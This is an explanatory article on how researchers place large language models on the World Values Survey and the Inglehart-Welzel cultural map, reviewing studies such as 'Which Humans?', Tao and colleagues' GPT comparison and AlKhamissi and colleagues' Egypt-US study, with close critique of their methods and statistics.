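# Large language models on the World Values Survey and the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map

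## How a survey of people becomes a score for a language model

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large bodies of text to predict which words come next. Their answers to questions about religion, abortion or authority can resemble those of some societies more than others, and since 2023 researchers have tried to measure this resemblance. Many use the World Values Survey (WVS), which social scientists designed for people, and the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, a chart that the survey's founder helped to develop. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024), for instance, placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the map beside 107 countries and territories. The meaning of such a placement depends on how the survey works, how positions on the map are calculated, and whether the questions measure values at all.

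### The survey and its respondents

The World Values Survey began in 1981, when the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and colleagues extended the European Values Study (EVS) to the rest of the world. It has since run seven waves. In each country, a national team draws a representative sample of adults living in private households, regardless of citizenship or language. For the 2017–2022 wave, the survey set the effective sample at 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants. Interviewers usually asked the questions face to face, though a few countries, including the United States and Japan, used the web, telephone or mail. Each team must have the English master questionnaire translated into every language that at least 15 percent of the population speaks.

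The European Values Study (EVS) asks the same core questions as the World Values Survey (WVS), so researchers can merge the two files into the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS). According to the EVS's *Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) 1981-2022*, the merged file holds 666,907 cases from 466 surveys in 118 countries and territories. The WVS alone has 442,473 cases from 108 countries and territories.

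That breadth is rare. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) criticised behavioural scientists for making broad claims about human psychology from samples drawn entirely from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. The habit has lasted, and *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (2026) cites studies in which WEIRD participants make up 70 to 90 percent of samples. Researchers call a language model WEIRD when its answers are close to those of such societies. The WVS has no WEIRD category, so anyone who uses the term has to say which countries it covers.

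### Ten questions and two axes

The cultural map uses ten of the full survey's several hundred variables. The University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* gives their wording and how closely each one correlates with its axis across 65 societies surveyed in 1990 and 1996. In the table below, a correlation of 1 would mean that the answer and the axis rank countries in the same order.

| Subject | Possible answers | Answer at the traditional or survival end | Correlation |
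|---|---|---|---|
| **Secular axis** | | **Traditional end** | |
| Importance of God | 1 to 10 | Very important | .91 |
| Autonomy index | −2 to 2 | Children should learn obedience and faith | .88 |
| Abortion | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | Never justifiable | .78 |
| National pride | 1 to 4 | Strong pride | .78 |
| More respect for authority | Good, don't mind, bad | Good | .72 |
| **Self-expression axis** | | **Survival end** | |
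| Post-materialism index | 1 to 3 | Order and stable prices come first | .86 |
| Happiness | 1 to 4 | Not very happy | .81 |
| Homosexuality | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | Never justifiable | .78 |
| Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do | Would never do | .77 |
| Trust | Most people can be trusted, or can't be too careful | Can't be too careful | .56 |

Two of the ten are composites. For the autonomy index, respondents pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home. The coder gives a 1 to each quality picked and a 2 to each one left out, adds the codes for religious faith and obedience, and subtracts the codes for independence and determination. Someone who picks independence and determination but neither of the others scores 4 − 2 = 2, and the opposite choice scores −2. For the post-materialism index, respondents choose the two most important of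 four national goals. Choosing order and the fight against rising prices scores 1, choosing free speech and more say in government scores 3, and choosing one from each pair scores 2.

In *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), Inglehart and his co-author Christian Welzel argue that economic development moves societies along both axes. In their account, the shift from farming to industry moves a society up the vertical axis, away from religion, national pride and obedience and toward secular-rational values. The later shift to a service and knowledge economy moves it right, toward self-expression values. People who grow up taking survival for granted worry less about order and economic security and care more about participation, tolerance and quality of life. Rich countries accordingly cluster at the upper right of the map and poor ones at the lower left.

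A country's position on the map depends on its history as well as its wealth. Inglehart and Welzel (2005) noted in *Exploring the Unknown* that English-speaking countries are more traditional than their wealth would predict, and that decades of communist rule left societies both more secular and more focused on survival than their incomes suggest. When the World Values Survey announced its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), it described the drift to the upper right as an "emancipatory moral progression", which presents that corner as morally better. Someone who finds a language model there and calls the result a bias is judging the same position differently.

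### From answers to coordinates

The ten questions have different scales, so the analyst first standardizes the answers. From each answer, the analyst subtracts the question's average and then divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. If the average on the abortion question were 4 and the standard deviation 3, an answer of 10 would become (10 − 4) / 3 = 2, or two standard deviations above average.

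The next step is a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ten standardized answers that varies most across respondents. People who call God very important also tend to want obedient children, so a single number can capture much of the information in both answers. The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Finally, varimax rotation turns the two axes so that each question counts heavily toward one and lightly toward the other. Each respondent now has two scores, PC1 for self-expression and PC2 for secular values.

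The map reduces ten indicators to two components. In Tao and colleagues' reconstruction, which used 393,536 responses from 2005 to 2022, these components account for 39 percent of the variation among individuals. Inglehart and Welzel report that they account for more than 70 percent of the variation among countries. The map therefore summarizes differences between national averages well, and differences between individuals much more roughly.

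The analyst then averages respondents into countries, weighting each person so that the sample matches the population, and rescales the result with two formulas that the WVS Association supplies:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Tao and colleagues rescaled each individual's scores and then averaged them. Averaging first would give the same answer because the formulas are linear. For example, component scores of 1.64 and 0.32 give a horizontal coordinate of 1.81 × 1.64 + 0.38, or about 3.35, and a vertical coordinate of 1.61 × 0.32 − 0.01, or about 0.51. This point is far toward self-expression and slightly toward secular values.

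Distance on the map is ordinary straight-line distance:

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

An imaginary country at (1.55, −1.89) lies 1.8 units to the left of that point and 2.4 units below it, so d = √(3.24 + 5.76) = 3. Studies that use the map call a small d between a model and a country "cultural alignment". This distance does not record direction, so two countries can be equally far from a model, one because its people are more religious and the other because they are less trusting.

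The units also differ between studies. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) average the standardized items on each axis with equal weights instead of using principal component analysis, so that the same rule applies to people and models. The average country on their map is 0.40 units from the centre, so a gap of one unit would be very large there but modest on the rescaled map.

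### Putting the questions to a model

Researchers put survey questions to a language model in a written prompt. Tao and colleagues' prompt first assigns the model a role ("You are an average human being responding to the following survey question."). It then gives the question and the scale, and instructs the model to reply with a number and no reasons. Without this instruction, the model may write a paragraph that can't be scored. Even with it, GPT-3.5-turbo declined to answer the abortion question in 30 of 1,070 cases.

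The researchers standardize the model's ten answers using the human averages and standard deviations, apply the human weights, and rescale the result. Because the axes are based only on people's answers, the procedure assumes, without testing, that a model's answers correlate with each other as people's do, and that a model that calls God unimportant also has, in some sense, a secular outlook.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. Tao and colleagues set it to zero, so the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. They vary the wording instead, replacing "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and average the results over ten versions. Another method is to ask the same question many times at a higher temperature and tally the replies. Daryani and colleagues object that the spread of a model's replies need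 not match the spread of opinion in any population. They instead ask the model what share of people would choose each option, repeat the request ten times, and take the mean.

How a model's answers are collected affects what its point on the map represents. If 60 percent of a country's people say that most people can be trusted, the country's average on that question lies between the two options. A model that must pick one option can only land on one of them. At temperature zero, with a single wording, the model is plotted like a single respondent among national averages, and individuals can fall almost anywhere on the map.

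Studies also differ in whom they tell the model to be, and this changes the question they answer.

When a prompt gives no country or personal background, the study records the model's default answer. Claims about whose values a model has usually rest on these default answers. But the prompt often still assigns a role, such as "average human being", and a model that took this role literally would give answers near the middle of the world's population. A default answer near Sweden on the map could therefore reflect either a leaning in the model or a poor estimate of what the average human thinks.

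In cultural prompting, researchers tell the model to answer as someone born and living in a named country. They then test how well it reproduces that country's average, which it can do well whatever its default answer. Daryani and colleagues also name a year, to test whether models can follow a society's changes over time.

Other studies describe a persona to the model, with details such as region, age and education, and compare the model's answers with those of real people who fit the description. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, did this with 93,312 generated characters. They grouped the answers by continent, type of residential area and education, and compared the spread of answers in each group with that of the matching group of real people. Their measure counts how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one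 spread into the other. They also placed the characters on the cultural map, but this is less informative because the descriptions already state how happy, trusting or proud each character is, so the model's answers partly repeat the prompt.

### What the scores mean for people

An instrument is reliable if repeated measurements give the same result, and valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

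The human survey is reliable, at least at the country level. Inglehart and Welzel found that national positions correlated at .95 from one wave to the next on the self-expression axis and at .92 on the secular axis. Other survey programmes, with different samples and sometimes different scales, gave nearly the same results. Trust levels in 28 European and African societies correlated at .92 with those from the European Social Survey and Afrobarometer, and life satisfaction in 97 countries correlated at .94 with results from the Gallup World Poll.

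Validity is harder to establish. One kind of evidence links survey answers to behaviour, and Tao and colleagues cite Aycinena, Rentschler and colleagues' *Social norms and dishonesty across societies* (2022) for it. That study used laboratory experiments on lying in ten countries and found that people who professed the strictest attitudes to rule-breaking were more likely to lie as much as the game allowed. So survey answers carry information about behaviour, but the behaviour can be the opposite of what the answers suggest.

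More basically, the same answer may not mean the same thing everywhere. Signing a petition is a small act in Norway but may be dangerous under a dictatorship, where "would never do" could reflect caution more than survival values. If an index measures the same value in every country, its questions should relate to that value in the same way in each. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), Alemán and Woods tested the WVS value indices and concluded that the indices did not meet this standard across the survey's full range of countries.

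Welzel and Inglehart replied the same year, in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, that the critics had applied the wrong test. They argued that a national average is meaningful because of how it correlates with things outside the survey, even when individuals' answers within a country are only weakly related to one another. Their 2010 article had already reported such correlations. Across all available societies, self-expression values correlated at .81 with income per head and at .85 with an index of effective democracy. The average correlation with ten measures of development rose from .57 among rich countries to .77 when poorer countries were included, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that data from poor countries are mostly noise.

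The reply is partly persuasive about national averages. But including a wider range of countries tends to raise correlations anyway, and a national score can track wealth closely even if some questions mean different things in different countries. The reply also leaves the critics' point about individuals mostly unanswered, because nobody has shown that a person's coordinates mean the same thing in Jordan as in Denmark.

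A language model is more like a single survey respondent than a country. It has no population whose individual quirks could cancel out, and averaging its answers over ten versions of a prompt removes only the effect of the wording. Its score can't be compared with its income per head or level of democracy, as a country's can. It also has no nation to be proud of and has never been asked to sign a petition, two subjects the survey covers. The closest thing it has to conduct is its other output, such as advice or draft emails, and Tao and colleagues caution against assuming that survey answers predict how a model behaves in those tasks.

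## The 2023 study "Which Humans?" and its finding that GPT answers like WEIRD populations

By 2023 researchers were regularly comparing language models with "humans". OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described "human-level performance" on professional and academic tests. The economist John Horton called language models "implicit computational models of humans" and proposed running economic experiments on them. Others gave GPT-3 questionnaires on personality and values and reported that it scored much like human samples. Some psychologists asked whether models could replace study participants. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues objected that researchers making such comparisons didn't specify which population they meant, although people around the world differ widely in trust, moral judgment and even their response to visual illusions. They found that GPT's answers resemble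 those of people in WEIRD societies.

### Treating GPT as another country

The team used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 94,278 people in 65 nations after cleaning. They asked GPT the survey's questions and collected 1,000 answers to each, to match the size of a national sample. A second round of cleaning left 262 variables. The team calls the model only "GPT" in the main text, but *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis that tabulates such studies, lists it as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced.

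Atari and colleagues used every variable that remained after data cleaning, rather than the ten questions and two fixed axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. They put the variables on a common scale and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which arranges countries in a tree so that those with the most similar answers share a branch. They treated GPT as a sixty-sixth country.

GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. "Which Humans?" repeated the comparison on six smaller sets of questions, including happiness, trust and economic values, and found similar patterns. GPT was especially close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

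### The correlation with distance from the United States

The study's best-known number is a correlation of −.70, which the authors built in five steps:

1. They averaged people's answers to each question within each nation, which gave every nation a list of averages.
2. They made a matching list from GPT's answers.
3. They correlated GPT's list with each nation's list. The result is that nation's similarity to GPT.
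4. They looked up each nation's cultural distance from the United States in an existing index, which covered 49 of the 65 nations.
5. They correlated the 49 similarity scores with the 49 distances.

Suppose the survey had only three questions and GPT's average answers were 2, 5 and 8. A nation with averages of 3, 5 and 7 would have a similarity of 1, the maximum, because its answers rise and fall with GPT's. A nation with averages of 7, 5 and 3 would score −1. The measure therefore compares the pattern of high and low answers, so a nation can score well without giving the same answers as GPT.

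The final correlation of −.70 means that the farther a nation is culturally from the United States, the less its answers tend to resemble GPT's. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity (.70² = .49). The result held when the authors correlated ranks instead of raw values (−.72), which limits the influence of extreme countries. It also held in a multilevel model that allowed for similarities between neighbouring countries. When the authors replaced cultural distance with measures of development, similarity to GPT correlated at .85 with the UN's Human Development Index, at .85 with the logarithm of income per head and at .69 with the share of people online.

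The −.70 correlation is less impressive than it looks because the cultural-distance index also comes from the World Values Survey. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) calculated the index from the survey answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. For each question, they divided the variation between two countries by the total variation, then averaged the results. Two countries score 0 if they have the same mix of answers, and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. Canada's distance from the United States is 0.026, and Egypt's is 0.234.

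Both sides of the correlation thus come from the same survey, a few years apart. If GPT answers like Americans, populations that answer differently from Americans will tend to answer differently from GPT too, much as cities far from Paris are also far from Versailles. The correlation would probably have been positive if GPT had answered like Ethiopians, so its direction was not guaranteed. But it adds little independent support for the finding that GPT's answers are close to Americans' answers.

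Distance from the United States is also a rough guide to how WEIRD a country is. On the index, Singapore (0.038) is closer to the United States than Great Britain (0.046), and Norway (0.124) is slightly farther than Turkey (0.120). Uruguay, one of GPT's two nearest neighbours, is about as far from the United States (0.084) as Zambia (0.083). Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that researchers may use the scale as a proxy for WEIRDness, but note that WEIRD nations can be quite distant from one another.

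The correlations with development are better evidence, since income and schooling figures don't come from the survey. The two correlations of .85, with human development and with income, are also stronger than the correlation of −.70, which suggests that GPT's answers may follow wealth more closely than American culture. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues found something similar in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), using 47 of the survey's questions, 64 countries and GPT-3.5 Instruct. They scored each country on the five parts of the WEIRD label. With all five in the same regression, only "Western" and "Rich" predicted how well the model matched a country, and "Rich" was the stronger predictor.

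### Word triads and the average person

Two further experiments did not use the World Values Survey. In the triad task, a participant sees three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and says which two are most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. Earlier research had found that people in WEIRD societies tend to choose by category and people elsewhere more often choose by relationship. Psychologists call the first analytic thinking and the second holistic thinking.

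Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 triads 1,100 times and compared its choices with those of 31 human populations. Its choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This result is useful because the task doesn't involve giving opinions. A company might train its model to sound tolerant about homosexuality or divorce, but it has no obvious reason to train it to pair hair with beard. But the human data are weaker than the survey's. All but one of the populations took the test on an online research platform, so those participants had internet access and some interest in taking psychological tests.

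The abstract of "Which Humans?" gives a correlation of −.70 for "cognitive psychological tasks", a phrase that fits the triads. In the body of the paper, that correlation is only for the survey answers. For the triads, the paper shows each population's average and reports no such correlation.

The other experiment tested how GPT describes an average person. Psychologists often ask participants to complete the sentence "I am…" several times. People in WEIRD societies tend to name personal traits and activities ("I am athletic"), while people elsewhere more often name family ties and social roles. The researchers asked GPT to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence, again 1,100 times. As they predicted, it mostly gave personal characteristics.

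This also suggests that GPT's Western-looking default answers to the survey may come from how it represents the average person. The comparison is loose, though, because the human participants described themselves while GPT described an average person.

### Near WEIRD societies but not one of them

"Which Humans?" concludes that language models "acquire a WEIRD psychology", but its data support a weaker claim, that GPT is closer to WEIRD populations than to others without closely resembling them. As a check on the clustering, Atari and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the 262 variables. The first two components, which accounted for 34.3 percent of the variation, again put GPT near WEIRD countries. On the third and fourth, GPT was an outlier, away from every human population. Atari and colleagues say plainly that GPT is an outlier among human populations, but the phrase "WEIRD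 psychology" leaves this out.

GPT's being an outlier may be less strange than it sounds, because its 1,000 answers to a question all come from one model. A single American compared with 65 national averages would probably look like an outlier too.

Atari, Xue and Park later criticised this kind of sampling themselves in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman et al., 2024), a broader warning they wrote with six co-authors. They compare repeating a prompt to asking the same participant a question again and again, and they list *Which Humans?* among the studies that did so. They argue that the spread of the replies reflects the model's confidence in its answer and does not measure how much people disagree. When they gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on moral values 1,000 times, the variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that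 of people from 19 populations, even at the most random settings.

This criticism undermines the stated reason for collecting 1,000 answers per question, which was to capture variance. It weakens the −.70 correlation less, because that calculation compares 49 nations and the number of answers per question does not inflate it.

Other findings in the 2024 paper bear on whether a survey measures the same thing in GPT as in people. Among 3,902 human participants, those who endorsed one moral value tended to endorse certain others, but GPT's answers were correlated in a substantially different way. The same may be true of its answers to the World Values Survey, in which case one secular-looking answer would be weak evidence about the others. GPT's answers also depended on wording. Adding an introduction to a personality questionnaire lowered its extraversion score by about half a standard deviation.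 The paper also warns that a model may have seen published questionnaires in its training data and be recalling familiar answers.

*Which Humans?* dealt with few of these problems. It varied the statistical method, the set of questions and the outside measures, and added two tasks of a different kind. To show that the survey is informative, it cited evidence that people's answers predict corruption, electoral fraud and the size of the shadow economy, but the main text reports no test of whether GPT's survey answers match what it does in other tasks, or of whether GPT keeps the same neighbours when the wording changes. Abdurahman and colleagues still accepted the main conclusion, citing the study as evidence that GPT's resemblance to people weakens outside WEIRD samples.

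### "WEIRD in, WEIRD out"

Atari and colleagues argue that models answer as WEIRD people do because they learn from text written mostly by WEIRD people, largely in English. To explain this, they adapted the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out," which means that bad data produce bad results. They also cite a UN estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access. Those people could have contributed little to the text that models learn from.

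The explanation is plausible, but "Which Humans?" could not test it because the study examined a finished model and had no comparison model trained on different text. The paper also mentions another possible source, the human feedback that companies use to make models less offensive, and the study's design can't separate the two. The correlation of .69 with internet use fits the explanation, but the link with income was stronger, and rich countries also have the most people online. Qi and colleagues found that measures of internet use and freedom only partly explained the pattern.

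### Other languages

If English prompts were the cause, asking in another language should change the result. Atari told the journalist Jake MacAndrew that his team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish. MacAndrew's article, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), reports that the results were "largely unchanged", but gives no figures and does not name the models. Spanish is also a weak test because it is a major European language with a lot of text online. A model could behave quite differently in Amharic or Urdu.

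Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, used far more languages but far fewer questions. They gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini 13 survey items that ask whether an action, such as divorce or tax evasion, is ever justifiable, in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. They asked each item ten times per language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of interviews in each.

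The model's answers varied by language but did not reliably become more like those of the language's speakers. They still matched answers from English-speaking and Western European countries most closely. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries whatever the language. "Which Humans?" is inconsistent about how the model compares with people in non-WEIRD countries. It describes the model as more restrictive than they are, but also describes WEIRD populations as more accepting, which would make the model more permissive.

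The model's answers did not resemble those of WEIRD populations on other subjects either. They almost always condemned tax evasion, fare dodging, benefit fraud and bribery, and did so more severely than people do in most countries. Its answers on political violence were generally more permissive than people's and varied more from country to country. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, so those answers could not have been based on any national population in the survey.

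## The two 2024 studies: GPT on the cultural map, and Egypt compared with the United States

Atari and colleagues showed that one GPT model answers more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. Two studies from August and September 2024 tested whether a user can change this by telling the model who to answer as or by writing to it in another language.

### Five GPT models on the map

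Tao and colleagues compared five models that OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and asked every question in English. They tested GPT-3 with only one of the ten wordings of the "average human being" prompt, because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others.

When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland on the cultural map, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands. Jordan was farthest away, at 4.10. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden (0.24) and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands (0.21). GPT-4 didn't match any country closely. The nearest was Australia, at 0.86.

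All five models leaned toward self-expression values. Tao and colleagues found more variation on the secular axis, and described GPT-4o as more secular and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional. But that difference can't be large, because they measured the two models at 0.45 and 0.21 units from the Netherlands, which puts them at most 0.66 units from each other.

The authors suggest three possible causes for the lean toward self-expression: the English prompts, skewed training text, and the values of OpenAI's American developers. They can't separate these causes, because every prompt was in English and every model came from OpenAI, which disclosed little about its training data after GPT-3. They also suggest that human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers during training, may have made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular. They say GPT-3 had no such training, yet it already leaned toward self-expression,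 so feedback can't be the only cause of that lean.

### Naming a country

Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, in which the prompt opens with a line such as "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". They did this for all 107 countries and measured how far each answer fell from the country's actual position on the map.

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries that moved closer |
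|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

GPT-3 improved for more countries than GPT-4o did, but its mean distance fell by only 0.28 units, against 0.85 for GPT-4o. This is possible because the share of countries that improve does not depend on the size of each change. For example, if eight countries in ten each move 0.4 units closer and the other two each move 0.2 units away, 80 percent have improved, and the mean gain is (8 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.28. If seven countries each move 1.6 units closer and three each move 0.9 units away, only 70 percent have improved, but the mean gain is (7 × 1.6 − 3 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.85.

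GPT-4o's changes were large in both directions. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Its distances from Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland also rose sharply. All four were already so close to the default answer that they had little room to improve, just as Jordan had little room to get worse. But that doesn't explain why naming Finland made GPT-4o's answers less like Finland's, or why the distance from Taiwan, which was not close to begin with, rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

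The question format may be partly responsible. If the model chooses the typical Finnish answer every time, it will describe someone more stereotypically Finnish than the average of all Finns. The distances alone can't confirm this because they don't show direction.

The default answer is also an easy baseline to beat, because it lies far out on the self-expression side of the map and is therefore a bad guess for most of the world. Tao and colleagues compare cultural prompting only with this default. A stricter test would check whether naming the country works better than guessing the world average for every country.

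### Values or knowledge?

GPT-4o's answers were 4.10 units from Jordan's position on the map by default, but only 0.36 units away when the same model was prompted to answer as a Jordanian. The default distance therefore can't be due to a lack of information about what Jordanians think. The closer match doesn't show that the model has Jordanian values either, just as a pollster can predict an election without agreeing with the winners. Cultural prompting mostly tests what information a model has learned about countries and whether it can use that information when told to.

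Daryani and colleagues tested this knowledge more directly in September 2026. They asked four recent models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8) to estimate how a country's adults would answer the ten questions. When the prompt named the country, the models' estimates fell on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when it didn't. This map has a smaller scale than Tao and colleagues', and the average country lies 0.40 units from its centre, so the models did better than guessing the centre every time when they were told the country. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries they placed worst.

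The models were much less accurate about how countries had changed. Daryani and colleagues used surveys of 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023 and named the year of each survey in the prompt. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced a median of 45 to 68 percent of the movement. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases. The team also tested whether each model placed a country's movement in the right period, rather than just moving it in the direction most countries were heading. Only Gemini passed every version of that test.

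When the prompt named no year, the survey that best matched a model's answer was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest one. This probably exaggerates how out of date the models are, because an error can move an answer closer to an older survey, but there are no later surveys for it to match. Still, adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt did not correct the answers. It changed the average distance by less than 0.01 units.

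Three of the four models also placed countries slightly too far toward self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units. This could come from the models' default lean or from an error about the countries themselves. It is small compared with the 0.32 to 0.38 units that the models gained from being told the country.

### Matched Egyptians and Americans

In the other 2024 study, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues tested models on individual respondents to the World Values Survey in Egypt and the United States. They chose 303 respondents from each country so that every Egyptian had an American counterpart of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They then described each person to a model by these traits and by region, and asked it to answer as that person would.

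The researchers used 30 survey questions. Eight were about trust, including trust in banks, the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund, and others covered politics, security, migration and religion. Only one, on signing petitions, is also among the ten used to build the cultural map. They asked each question in four phrasings, in English and in Arabic, and took the most common of five answers to each phrasing.

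They scored the answers in two ways. The hard score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the real person's. The soft score gives partial credit when the options have an order:

soft score = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (number of options − 1)

If the model answers 8 and the person answered 5 on a ten-point scale, the soft score is 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 and the hard score is 0. When the options have no order, or the person said "don't know", the soft score also requires an exact match. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged these scores over all people and questions and reported the averages out of 100.

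Across four models and both languages, the average soft score was 59.07 for the Americans and 47.16 for the Egyptians. The average hard scores were 33.78 and 27.03. All four models were significantly closer to the Americans on the soft score. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't limit this claim to the soft score, but on the hard score AceGPT, a model with extra training in Arabic, did slightly better on Egyptians (29.72) than on Americans (27.69).

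AceGPT is LLaMA-2, a mostly English model from Meta, trained further on Arabic and English text. Comparing the two models helps test the effect of training text, which Atari and colleagues had blamed for GPT's Western answers without having such a pair to compare. When asked in Arabic, AceGPT scored 49.49 on the Egyptians, against 44.67 for LLaMA-2. When asked in English, it scored 54.55 on the Americans, against 63.90 for LLaMA-2, so it lost about twice as much on the Americans as it gained on the Egyptians.

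AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the model lost some knowledge of American culture. Another possibility is that its answers became more erratic, which would tend to make them a poor match for anyone's. Its consistency score across different English phrasings of the same question was 62 out of 100, compared with 79 for LLaMA-2.

The models also did better on people of higher social class and education, on men, and on older people. The evidence for people with a lower education is weak, because only seven of the 303 descriptions were of them.

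Finally, the team tried "anthropological prompting". They gave GPT-3.5 a short guide to thinking like an anthropologist, covering topics such as insider and outsider perspectives, family ties and income, and told it to write a paragraph of reasoning before answering. With English prompts, the soft score for Egyptians rose from 0.483 to 0.510. The gain is small and may have come from the reasoning alone, since the new prompt added the guide and the reasoning together.

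### How much of the gap is real?

The headline gap of 11.9 points depends on which answers are counted. To focus on differences between the cultures, AlKhamissi and colleagues dropped a question for a matched pair whenever the Egyptian and the American had given the same answer. In the remaining cases, any answer that exactly matches one member of a pair must be wrong for the other, which magnifies any lean a model has. With all answers included, the scores in an appendix average about 58.5 for the Americans and 50.7 for the Egyptians, and the gap shrinks to 7.7 points.

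The highest score a model could achieve is also unclear. Two Egyptians of the same age, sex, class, education, marital status and region will still disagree about many things, so even a perfect model would score well below 100. If Egyptians who share a description disagree more than Americans who share one, the maximum score is lower for Egypt. The researchers could have estimated each country's maximum by using one person's answers to predict those of another with a similar description, but they report no such comparison.

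The soft score is also biased toward countries whose people choose the middle of the scale. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 10 at random. It will be off by 2.5 points on average for a person who answered 5, which gives a score of 0.72, but by 4.5 points for a person who answered 1 or 10, which gives only 0.50. A country with many moderate answers would therefore look well aligned even with a model that answered at random. A country where many people said "don't know" would score lower, since that answer earns no partial credit.

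AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report whether either applied here. But the average hard score, which gives no credit for near misses, is also higher for the Americans, so the shape of the soft score can't be the whole explanation.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) provide better evidence that the gap is real in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They asked models to estimate the spread of answers to 144 survey questions and compared the estimates with answers from 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was closest to the United States (0.897 out of 1) and farthest from Egypt (0.786). They also compared each country with average human opinion, and found that Egypt was farther from the model than its distance from that average would predict. AlKhamissi and colleagues happened to choose two countries near opposite ends of the range, which makes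 their result more believable but a poor guide to the size of the gap between most countries.

### The language of the prompt

AlKhamissi and colleagues state in their abstract that models align better with a culture when asked in its main language, but their results are less consistent. Arabic raised the soft score for Egyptians by 3.07 points with GPT-3.5, 3.34 with AceGPT and 1.53 with mT0-XXL, a multilingual model, but lowered it by 3.28 with LLaMA-2. English gave better results for Americans with three models and worse results with mT0-XXL. On average, using a country's main language raised the score by about one point, compared with a gap of 11.9 points between the countries. With the dropped answers included, Arabic has no average advantage for Egyptians (50.6 in Arabic and 50.8 in English).

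The researchers' use of Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians don't speak in daily life, may have hurt the results. They expect Egyptian dialect to work better with a model trained on enough of it.

Liu and colleagues found a more consistent effect in eight other languages, including Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish. They tested eight models on ten countries with three kinds of prompt. Using the language of the local questionnaire improved the match in over 82 percent of the 240 combinations, but the improvements were modest. For China, switching from English to Chinese raised the average score from 0.812 to 0.837. Naming China in an English prompt raised it to 0.836, and naming China in a Chinese prompt raised it to 0.859.

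Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, reached a less encouraging result with Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They told six models from Google and OpenAI to imagine asking ten random people about a topic, without naming a country, and compared the share in favour with real survey results. Five of the six models were closer to Americans than to local people in Dutch, three were in Danish, and none were in Portuguese. Models with better language skills did not consistently match local opinion more closely. Among Google's models they did in every language, but among OpenAI's models the relationship was negative in Dutch and not significant in Danish or Portuguese.

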